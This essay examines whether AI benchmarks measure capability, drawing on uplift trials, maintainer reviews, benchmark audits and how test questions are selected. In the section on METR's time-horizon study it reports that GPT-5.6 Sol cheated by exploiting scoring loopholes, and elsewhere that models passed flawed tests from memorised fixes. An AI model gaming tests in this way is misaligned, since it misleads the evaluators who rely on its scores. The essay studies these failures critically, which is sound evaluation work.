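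The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. They were randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

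Hong and colleagues had registered their main outcome in advance as success at all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus). Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five without (6.6 percent) succeeded at all three, a difference well within chance. The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with them and 55.3 percent without, but chance could plausibly explain that gap too (p = 0.059).

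Since so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which estimates how probable each size of effect is given the data. They estimated that a novice with models is about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort as a novice without them. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

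It is hard to say whether these results contradict the benchmarks, because a benchmark score doesn't imply a definite success rate for novices. Someone has to estimate that rate. Subject experts and people with strong forecasting records had predicted that 27 percent would complete the core tasks with models and 12 percent without. At 27 percent, about 21 of the 77 novices with models would have finished, but only four did. The forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work was. But they had also predicted that models would multiply the chance of success by 2.25 (27/12), and the trial's interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't rule out their prediction about how much the models would help, at least in part because it could not test that prediction well. By Hong and colleagues' own calculation, a trial with so few successes had a 36 percent chance of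 detecting a doubling of the odds.

If there is a real gap between benchmarks and laboratory work, several explanations are possible. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. Some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of those with access never uploaded an image, although people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The models also often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Blocked answers are an unlikely explanation because the models ran without safety classifiers.

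If the models gave bad advice, the benchmarks overstated the models' capabilities. If novices could not get or use good advice, the benchmarks may have measured the models correctly, and the mistake was to infer from the scores what novices would achieve. A future trial could distinguish between the two explanations by adding a group in which an expert questions the model and a novice carries out the instructions.

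The trial's main strength is randomisation, which should have made talent, patience and prior knowledge about equal in the two groups. A clear difference would therefore have been an effect of access to the models. But the trial compared only access to models with no access, and participants could switch freely between companies' products. It therefore can't show whether a benchmark ranks models correctly, which would require a separate group for each model. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in growing cells, researchers would need about 200 people per group. The team with the causal reasoning test would need about 600 participants for its three models, and newer models would probably replace all three before the trial ended. Better models can also make such trials harder to run. METR's trials of software developers became unreliable partly because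 developers withheld work that they expected AI to speed up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

### Authors who grade an agent's research

Outcomes can also be judgments by people who wanted the work done. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers, with six days for each and $3,000 to spend on the model. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up or remember the answers. One of the researchers behind each original paper, who had just spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

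The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves, repairing broken computing jobs and running hundreds of experiments. They also started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness, they saw most of the same failures.

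On research tasks with a fixed metric, such as making a small language model train faster, agents had already beaten human experts. The reviewers' verdicts on the papers were worse than those results would lead one to expect, which suggests that "AI research" covers at least two abilities and that benchmarks with automatic scoring mostly measure one of them. But two papers are a small sample, and the questions may have been unusually hard.

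The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each reviewer had already answered the question in a different way. Expert verdicts are also noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of the decisions. Noise is unlikely to explain a score of 1 or 2, which is far from acceptance, but a single verdict on a borderline paper would be weak evidence.

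Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Before sharing any results, they collected predictions from twelve collaborators. The median prediction was a 30 percent chance that the agents would produce a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The outcome therefore didn't just confirm what the team already believed.

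The team members could all accept that the agents' papers were bad, but they still could not agree on which construct the failures revealed. Some saw a lack of creativity, others poor judgement, and others a tendency to become locked into an early idea.

The study also shows why testing a judge requires good work as well as bad. The agents had an AI reviewer that read every draft and never recommended acceptance, and the human experts rejected both final papers too. Because both papers were bad, this agreement doesn't distinguish a reviewer with good judgement from one that rejects everything.

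### Patches that pass tests and patches that maintainers accept

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines whether maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project's code, would merge AI-written patches. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for fixing software, counts a patch as correct if it passes automated tests. Four maintainers from three open-source projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and said whether they would merge each one. As examples of good work, METR also included 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know who had written each patch.

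The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human patches. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100 percent. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower than they did on the benchmark. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

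We can check METR's adjustment with a simple model. Let g be the share of a model's patches that are good enough to merge, h the chance that a maintainer accepts a good patch, and f the chance that a maintainer accepts a bad one. The share accepted is then

a = g·h + (1 − g)·f

which gives

g = (a − f) / (h − f)

METR's method amounts to setting f to zero. In its illustration, a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50 percent. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and METR found a valid patch for only one of those issues. If we set f at 4 percent to reflect this, the adjusted score becomes 47 percent, so the simplification makes little difference. It would make more difference if maintainers accept bad patches that pass the tests more often than bad patches that fail them. The small number of human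 patches matters more. With only 47 patches, the true value of h could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 percent, which would put the adjusted score anywhere from 62 down to 42 percent. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

The human patches served as a reference standard for the maintainers, but they had that status only because of earlier decisions by maintainers. The regress that Cronbach and Meehl complained about does limited harm here, because the adjustment requires only that most of those earlier decisions were sound. The new decisions were also not fully independent of the benchmark, because METR had told the maintainers that the patches passed automated tests. This may have made the maintainers more lenient, which would mean the true gap is larger than the measured one.

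The gap does not necessarily reflect a limit on what the models can do. They had one attempt at each patch, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Many of the rejected patches also solved the problem but in poor style. METR says better prompting might fix much of this. The study supports the narrower claim that a benchmark score of 60 percent does not mean a model can resolve 60 percent of a project's issues unaided.

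The study provides much weaker evidence about the pace of progress. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also about a year old.

METR's maintainers were making hypothetical decisions about old issues. Public code repositories record thousands of real decisions, but these are harder to interpret.

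A real merge may only repeat the result of the automated tests, and a quick one is weak evidence that anyone studied the code. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined 387 AI-written changes to build code, the scripts that assemble a program from its parts. Developers merged 61.4 percent of them, in most cases immediately after the automated checks passed and without changing anything. In *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), half of the merged AI changes were merged within 0.03 hours (less than two minutes), compared with 2.65 hours for human changes.

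Real maintainers also react to who wrote a change. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 79.5 percent of respondents said they would probably accept a human's addition to a project's tests without further explanation if it had passed the automated checks, while 61.5 percent said the same of an AI's addition. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found some maintainers who refused AI contributions on principle, and others whose only stated reason for refusing was that the code looked AI-generated. In most of the cases it examined, the maintainers gave no reason.

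The choice of project also affects merge rates. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow code. The project's past rate of merging such work and the agent's own track record explained more about which fixes were merged than anything about the fixes themselves. An agent could therefore look better than its rival because its users work on projects that merge such fixes more often. A merge also doesn't show how well the code holds up, so *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) argues for tracking the code afterwards and measuring what it costs to maintain.

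METR's artificial arrangement avoids several of these problems because its maintainers did not know the source of a patch and all the models worked on the same issues, but these controls also make it more like a test. FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, is even more like a test. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours per task defining what would count as mergeable in their own projects. Each task has hidden tests and weighted requirements, and a patch that fails any essential requirement scores zero (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

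This makes maintainers' standards easy to apply to every new model. But once the standards are written into a scoring rule, they are part of another benchmark, and a patch can satisfy the list even though the maintainer who wrote the list would reject the patch. Cognition acknowledges that such grading is subjective and describes its quality checks. The most direct check would be to show maintainers new patches without their scores and see whether their decisions match the scores.

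### Test-takers whose skill is known in advance

METR used good patches to check its maintainers. Researchers can similarly check a benchmark with test-takers whose ability they already know something about.

The simplest check is an agent that does nothing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which do-nothing agents passed 38 percent of a set of airline booking tasks. We can see that something is wrong without a theory of booking skill. An agent that scores 50 percent on those tasks beats the do-nothing agent by only 12 points out of a possible 62.

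People of known expertise can serve as a reference too. Experts do much better than non-experts on GPQA, which Salaudeen and colleagues take as evidence that its questions require specialised knowledge. This is good evidence about people, but it doesn't automatically apply to models, because a model may have reached the same answers in a way no person could, such as by remembering millions of pages.

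A model trained to have a particular skill would be a closer reference. The group with the causal reasoning test could extend the earlier comparison of two trained copies to five copies of a small model, each with a different share of causal problems in its extra training text. Suppose that it then tries its own test and a rival test on all five:

| Share of causal problems | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
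|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the group's test | 30 | 52 | 61 | 66 | 68 |
| Score on the rival test | 30 | 36 | 45 | 57 | 70 |

Both tests rank the copies in the expected order, which a test of something unrelated probably would not do. But the first 25 percent of causal problems accounts for 58 percent of the total gain on the group's test and only 15 percent on the rival test. The group cannot tell which test measures the differences between copies correctly, because it knows what each copy was trained on but not how much skill each gained. De Luc's mixtures had the same weakness, because he had to assume that every degree takes the same amount of heat. The group would have to assume that every causal problem adds the same amount of skill, which is less plausible than De Luc's assumption because practice often helps less as it accumulates. The group can check the order by assuming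 only that more practice does not make a model worse.

The group also has to assume that the problems teach causal reasoning and not some trick that works on both the problems and the test. To check part of this, it could train another copy of the model on multiple-choice questions about sports results, so that the copy practises the format and learns nothing about causes. If the copy's score on the causal test rises from 30 to 45, practising the format alone added 15 points to that model's score. Campbell and Fiske's table gives a similar answer only if skill and format are independent across existing models, whereas here the group controls the training.

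Models that lack a skill are harder to make. A developer can train a model to stop answering causal questions correctly, but checking whether the model has lost the skill or only stopped showing it requires a valid test of the skill. Keeping causal problems out of the training text from the start would be safer, but this is practical only for small models, and almost any large collection of text contains explanations of why things happen. Results from small models also may not extend to large ones.

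### Errors that come from different places

All of these checks depend on choices that need defending. Hong and colleagues had to decide how much virus counts as success, and they lowered the threshold after the sessions had ended, though before they knew which group had done better. What a novice achieves depends on the novice, the laboratory and the model. Anyone who treats the result as a measure of the model has assumed a law connecting the two. On this objection, outcomes are just more readings, and the problem of coordination applies to them too.

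Caban adds that agreement can be worthless when the judges all see the same distorted evidence. Many agent benchmarks use a language model to play the customer, and changing that model can change an agent's success rate by up to 9 points. Compared with real people, the simulated customers make agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Judges who score those conversations could agree perfectly and all be misled. Caban says that even agreement with a human reference shows only consistency with that reference, not correctness.

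The objection is right that outcomes are not a direct view of capability. But a check doesn't have to be free of error. It has to have errors that are unrelated to the benchmark's, as Perrin's and Millikan's measurements of Avogadro's number did. The earlier example of a test made up of causal reasoning, format skill and noise, with variances of 1, 2 and 1, shows how much this is worth. Suppose that each model also helps one user with a real task, and that the outcome is the sum of the model's causal reasoning (variance 1) and everything that comes from the user and luck (variance 3). The table compares the new test's correlations with what they would be if neither benchmark measured causal reasoning at all:

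| New test correlated with | Tests measure causal reasoning | Tests measure only format and noise |
|---|---|---|
| An older test in the same format | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| The outcome for one user | 0.25 | 0 |

The correlation with the outcome, though low, is better evidence that the test measures something besides format, because it disappears when causal reasoning is taken out of the test. The correlation with the older test is much higher but hardly changes when causal reasoning is taken out of both tests.

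If 20 randomly chosen users worked with each model, averaging their results would cut the variance from users and luck from 3 to 0.15 and raise the correlation to about 0.47. For 50 models, this would take 1,000 users. With ever more users, the correlation would approach 0.50, the test's true correlation with causal reasoning. So in this example, a large enough trial can average out the noise from mixing model and user.

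The calculation assumes that causal reasoning is the only thing the test and the outcome share. But the general factor behind most benchmark scores may also affect outcomes, so the group would have to show that its test predicts outcomes better than a plain average of other benchmarks. Comparing copies of one model that were further trained in different ways avoids much of this difficulty, because the copies have the same size, age and original training.

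A follower of Bridgman would see the low correlation of 0.25 as a sign that the test and the outcome define separate concepts. Chang could use the test and the outcome to correct each other, for example by questioning both the benchmark result and the maintainers' judgment when they conflict over a patch. Borsboom would value the trained copies most, because deliberately changing a skill and seeing the score change is close to what his second condition requires.

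Averaging over users fails when the same model helps some people and misleads others. An experienced mechanic may get more from model C, whose brief explanations she can check, while an apprentice may do better with the slower and simpler model B. Testing more users would make the average more precise, but it would still describe neither mechanics nor apprentices, and a different mix of the two could reverse the ranking. The group would have to report results separately for each kind of user.

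## Whether revising benchmarks makes them more accurate

Chang's answer to the circularity problem relies on epistemic iteration, in which people use results from an imperfect instrument to correct it. Benchmark developers also revise their tests, and in 2026 they found serious faults in several of the best-known ones. On Chang's account, this could be an early stage of the process that made thermometers more accurate. A sceptic would reply that developers release a new test whenever models start doing well on the old one, so each test suits current models but comes no closer to measuring a capability.

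To show that a revision was a correction, developers need grounds for it that don't depend on how the models scored. If they call a question faulty only because a good model got it wrong, they have assumed the ranking that the test was supposed to provide.

### FrontierMath's answer key

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and vetted by mathematicians. It originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were correct but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores. It released a second version a month later. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the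 original 350.

Models helped to find problems that might have wrong official answers, but a mathematician can follow a derivation and see that an answer is wrong without knowing how any model scored. Outsiders have to take this partly on trust, because Epoch AI did not name the model that assisted the review and all but 12 of the problems are private. If the reviewers had replaced official answers with whatever a strong model gave, the revision would have raised that model's score without correcting anything.

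According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), models rank similarly on the new version, but their scores are higher across the board. This is what one would expect if no model could get credit for a faulty problem. A model that solves a share s of the sound problems then scores

(1 − q)·s

where q is the share of faulty problems. Since q is the same for every model, the faults can't change the order. They do lower the ceiling. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of the 300 problems, so a perfect mathematician would have scored about 57 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50 percent on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On this assumption it was already solving about 87 percent of the sound problems.

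The gaps between models also change. If one model scored 29 percent on the old version and another scored 50, they would be 0.9 units apart on the logistic curve. Their scores on the sound problems would be about 50 and 87 percent, or 1.9 units apart. Faults that don't change the models' ranking can therefore halve the measured gap between them, and can make progress seem to stall at an unnoticed ceiling.

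How much the corrections changed any one model's score is less certain. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by a consultancy that sells model evaluations, gives before-and-after figures for GPT-5.5 on Tier 4, about 35 and 72.5 percent, and attributes most of the rise to the corrected problems. The corrections and removals can't explain the whole rise. The first figure corresponds to 17 of the 48 private problems. If GPT-5.5 had then solved all 12 corrected problems, and had never solved any of the 7 that Epoch AI removed, it would have had 29 of the remaining 41, or 71 percent. If it solved the corrected problems only as often as the unchanged ones, it would have reached about 59 percent. The two figures come from reports made at different times, so different settings may explain part of the rise. For problems where only the official answer changed, Epoch AI could isolate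 the effect by marking the same saved answers with both the old and new keys.

### Tests that reject working code

SWE-bench Verified is itself a revision of an older benchmark. To make it, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems in 2024, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems.

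In one problem, the task is to add support for Python's type hints to a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another problem, the description covers only one of three bugs that the original developer fixed together, but the tests check all three. An engineer can see either fault by comparing the description with the tests, without relying on any view about which model is best.

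But o3 did influence which problems the engineers examined. They looked only at problems it often failed, so they were likely to find tests that are too strict and unlikely to find tests that are too lenient. Such an audit can raise scores but will rarely lower them. METR's maintainers had found tests that were too lenient, since they would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed.

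Of the 500 problems, 82 are faulty. If no model could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent. But some models passed problems they should have failed, so the slow rise in the best published score, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, may not mean that models were approaching that limit. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted, apparently because the model remembered the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the problems, and each could reproduce details of some original fix or problem description.

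Faulty problems can reverse a ranking if some models pass them from memory, but not if every model fails them. Suppose one model solves 90 percent of the 418 remaining problems and none of the 82 faulty ones, while a rival solves 85 percent of the 418 and passes 31 of the faulty ones from memory. Over all 500 problems, the first model scores 75 percent and the rival 77.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a longer and more realistic test built in much the same way. Scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each of these by running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This procedure found 200 broken tasks. Separately,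 five engineers reviewed each flagged task before seeing the automated analysis, and they judged 249 of them broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The engineers judged only 66 percent of the tasks sound, so a model that scored 80.3 percent must have earned at least 14 points on broken ones. They considered overly lenient tests the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, which could explain up to 9.4 of those points. That leaves about 5 points earned on tasks with misleading descriptions, hidden requirements or overly strict tests, where the model may have guessed well or remembered the solutions.

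The engineers judged tasks more harshly than the agents did, whereas *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) warns that automated auditors flag too much. Both can be right, because OpenAI's engineers saw only tasks that the filter had already flagged. If OpenAI had also shown them some unflagged tasks, it could have estimated how often engineers call a sound task broken and how many faults the filter misses. The environmental science benchmark has a stricter procedure. Its 436 problems come from textbooks, with printed answers that no model wrote. An automated flag marks a problem only as possibly faulty. An expert then decides whether to repair, regenerate or remove the faulty part, and anything repaired goes through all the checks again.

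### Questions that models fail

The way developers choose questions for new tests gives the sceptic better evidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a large collection of expert-written questions on many subjects. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. They could submit an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model was allowed to be right, because its answer might have been a guess.

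Selection for difficulty has a good purpose, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. But a question with a wrong official answer also defeats every good model, so the filter lets through nearly all the faulty questions and only some of the sound ones. Let w be the share of proposed questions that are faulty, and s the share of sound questions that the filter removes because a model can answer them. The share of faulty questions among those that remain is

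w / (w + (1 − w)(1 − s))

If 5 percent of the proposed questions are faulty, and the filter removes the 80 percent of sound questions that models can answer but none of the faulty ones, 21 percent of the final set will be faulty. If better models can answer 95 percent of the sound questions, the figure rises to 51 percent. Filtering with stronger models therefore makes the test worse unless human reviewers catch the faults. The same effect helps explain why OpenAI found so many faults among the problems that o3 failed.

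*HLE-Verified* (2026) found many faults in Humanity's Last Exam and revised it. Eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose statement or official answer had been wrong.

Filtering out the questions a model answers correctly makes comparisons with that model unfair, even after the answer key is corrected. Suppose two models each answer 60 percent of a pool of questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. If developers drop every question the first model gets right, its score falls to zero while the second model still gets 60 percent. For *KMMMU* (2026), a test based on Korean exams, developers ran four models over 68,214 questions and kept the 3,466 that all four missed. They say the filter selects only for difficulty, and they establish the questions' validity separately, using source answer keys and human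 checks. Those checks address faulty questions, but a comparison between one of the four models and a fifth would still be unfair.

Developers can fit a test to current models without any such filter. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis points out that people design and choose benchmarks to separate the models they have now or expect soon. He suspects that progress on Epoch AI's index seemed to speed up in 2024 because of a shift towards tests that suit the newest models. WeirdML, a single benchmark that did not change in this way, shows no acceleration that year. This is consistent with Lewis's suspicion, but one benchmark is weak evidence.

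### When scores shape the next model

AI companies see their benchmark scores and train the next model with those scores in mind, even if they keep the test questions out of the training data. Thermometer makers didn't have this problem, because water doesn't change its boiling point in response to being measured. Koyejo notes in *Compass and certificate* that some companies train more than others on tasks that resemble a test, which isn't cheating but still distorts the ranking.

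Holding back part of a test gives a partial check on whether a model was trained on the answers. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to many of its problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the Tier 1–3 problems that Epoch AI had not held back and 42 percent of those it had, as one might expect if the solutions had leaked into training. On Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the problems that had not been held back and 55 percent of those that had. Epoch AI considers neither difference statistically significant. Such a comparison could reveal training on particular solutions, but it can't detect general practice on problems of the same type, because that would raise both scores.

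*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more broadly that measurement is "inherently unstable" because benchmarks belong to the same competitive system as the models. Developers, and increasingly the models themselves, adapt to whatever evaluators look for. A harder or more secret benchmark only delays the problem, because they will adapt to that one too. The essay compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended.

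The essay overstates how quickly this happens. It describes models as adapting while evaluators are still testing them, but a language model's weights normally stay fixed during a test. Models adapt when a company trains the next version, so evaluators have time to compare the old version with the new one. The essay's remedies also work only if someone can detect the decay. It recommends regular reviews of whether scores still correlate with the outcomes they are supposed to track, and expiry dates for benchmarks that nobody has revalidated. Such reviews would find nothing if training had absorbed every possible check, but OpenAI's engineers found flaws because they could read a test and a problem description without relying on a score.

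Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, thinks that the trouble starts in the design of the test, before any training. Someone who writes a benchmark has to decide what counts as evidence of a capability, which amounts to having a theory of that capability. He distinguishes the resulting circularity from contamination, in which test questions leak into training data, and from Goodhart's law, the observation that optimising a measure makes it drift from its target. Under Goodhart's law the target stays fixed, but Kalaitzidis argues that it moves too. If researchers spent years improving scores on written questions like the one about the barometer, "causal reasoning" might come to mean answering such questions. Few people would then build systems that learn about causes by acting on the world, and no benchmark would show the loss.

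He proposes that developers start from the claimed capability, work out which mechanisms it requires, and check whether a system without those mechanisms could still pass the test. His example is a proposal for machines that learn on their own by interacting with the world. He complains that its designers propose an architecture that departs from current practice but judge success by tests with fixed solutions, which a system that never learns from feedback might also pass.

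This requirement is too strict to apply to every benchmark. Regnault chose a good thermometer without a correct account of what heat is, and a company that wants its software fixed may not care how a model does it. But Kalaitzidis identifies something the audits did not examine. Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath's answers but did not revisit the assumption that solving problems with a checkable final answer demonstrates mathematical ability. Cavendish and De Luc, by contrast, could not get a reliable fixed point until they had defined "boiling point" more precisely. Kalaitzidis also says that people should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict how models behave in new conditions as well as his criteria do.

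### One model, three time horizons

A model can also raise its score during a test by exploiting the scoring to pass without doing the task as intended. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Sol cheated often enough that the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
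|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not regard any of these estimates as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the situation to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. The first ruling puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and the last puts it far ahead. The two estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is about 20 months of progress at the pace METR measured from 2023.

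More attempts would narrow the intervals but would not show which row to use, because each row measures something different. Marking cheating as failure is reasonable for someone who wants to know how often Sol does the work it is given. It may understate what Sol could do, since a model that takes a shortcut might have managed the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits Sol for its skill at finding weaknesses in a test, which is a different capability from software engineering. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so that choice is not neutral.

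A small example shows why the three rulings produce scores in this order. If a model solves four of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails two, its success rate is 40 percent when testers count cheating as failure, 67 percent when they discard those attempts and 80 percent when they count cheating as success. Testers could find out what the model can do honestly by closing the loopholes and rerunning the four tasks it cheated on, but they would still have to decide what counts as a loophole.

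Raising a model's marks can lower its estimated horizon. Lewis reports that if one edits the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passes every short task it had failed, its estimated horizon falls by about a quarter. This happens because a single curve has to fit both short and long tasks. Perfect marks on the short ones make the best-fitting curve steeper, so it drops to 50 percent at a shorter task length.

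METR judged Sol's capability using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. These may be sensible guides, but if analysts then add that judgement to the trend as a new data point, they will be using the trend to confirm itself.

### A direction without a level

Koyejo accepts much of the case against benchmarks but still thinks they are useful. A benchmark can be "a bad thermometer and a good compass". Its scores may mean little, but how they rank systems still shows developers which direction is an improvement. His main evidence comes from a new test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues built in 2019 for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs used in image recognition. Existing systems were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set, but those that had done best on the old set also did best on the new one.

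The idea that rankings are more stable than scores fits FrontierMath, where the scores changed but the ranking hardly did. It fits SWE-bench Verified less well, because memorizing particular fixes can help some models more than others. Koyejo makes the same reservation. The ImageNet result shows that a ranking can hold on a new, harder sample of the same task, but he doesn't extend it to leaked questions or to unequal training for the test. A ranking can also be stable without measuring the intended capability, as when a general knowledge quiz happens to rank models correctly for causal reasoning.

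How much this matters depends on what people do with the score. A development team that follows a misleading ranking may waste a training run, but this usually harms only the team. When someone uses a score to certify that a system is ready, an error may harm other people. If a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 60 percent on Tiers 1–3 of the original FrontierMath, and no model could get credit for the faulty problems, the rule would never have applied to any model, however good. A developer could still have used the same benchmark to find out which of two models was better at mathematics.

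### Benchmark revision by thermometry's conditions

Like the objects thermometer makers measured, a released model with fixed weights is stable, so developers can run it on the old and new versions of a test to see what the revision changed. A company's successive models are a less stable basis for comparison, because each may have learned from discussion of the last test. Epoch AI has a plan for this in a newer benchmark of 68 mathematical problems, all unsolved as of August 2026. If someone publishes a solution before a later model's training data ends, Epoch AI can drop that problem and compare all models on the rest. This keeps published solutions from skewing the comparison, but the remaining problems will be the ones that have gone unsolved longest, so falling scores need not mean that models have got worse.

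Thermometer makers also had fixed points. SWE-bench has two that anyone can reproduce, since the tests for each problem must fail on the original code and pass with the original developer's fix. The audits show that a test can give the right verdict at both points and still reject other correct solutions, much as mercury, alcohol and water thermometers agree in ice and steam but disagree at the temperatures in between. A mathematical proof is a better reference because it can show that an answer is right regardless of who found it.

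Regnault went on to compare instruments, and later physicists had methods with different sources of error. SWE-bench Pro was a poor replacement for SWE-bench Verified because it shared a source of error with it. Developers drew both benchmarks from the histories of existing software projects, with tests written to check one particular change, and both had some overly strict tests. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, which should at least have different faults. Using models as auditors carries a related risk, because an auditor that shares a misconception with the tested models may report a correct official answer as an error.

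A model's agreement with an answer key can be good evidence that the key is correct when the answers are hard to guess. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the revised Tier 4, where a guess has less than a 1 percent chance of being right. At most about five of the 41 private problems can still have wrong answers, unless the model and the reviewers made the same mistakes or solutions leaked. This bound doesn't depend on knowing how good Fable 5 is at mathematics.

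Corrections also have to converge, as they did in Fahrenheit's problem with the vessel, where each round left an error one-eleventh as large as the last. Successive reviews of benchmarks have instead found more faults than people expected. According to Digital Applied, early human checks of FrontierMath suggested that about 5 percent of problems needed correction, but the later review put the figure at 42 percent. Engineers had carefully reviewed SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI found 82 faulty problems in it. This is probably because people searched harder and had better tools, not because the tests got worse. Another review of FrontierMath, by people who had no part in the last one and using a different model or none, would show whether the number of faults is now shrinking.

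Benchmark developers most lack a theory that predicts how large a benchmark's errors should be, whereas Joule and Thomson could predict the errors of gas thermometers. Developers can make a modest start with the faults they already understand. If a wrong answer key was the only reason models got no credit for a question, then after reviewers correct the key, models should do about as well on it as on sound questions of similar difficulty. If they do much worse, the question probably has another fault, and if they do much better, the reviewers may have repaired it to suit the models.
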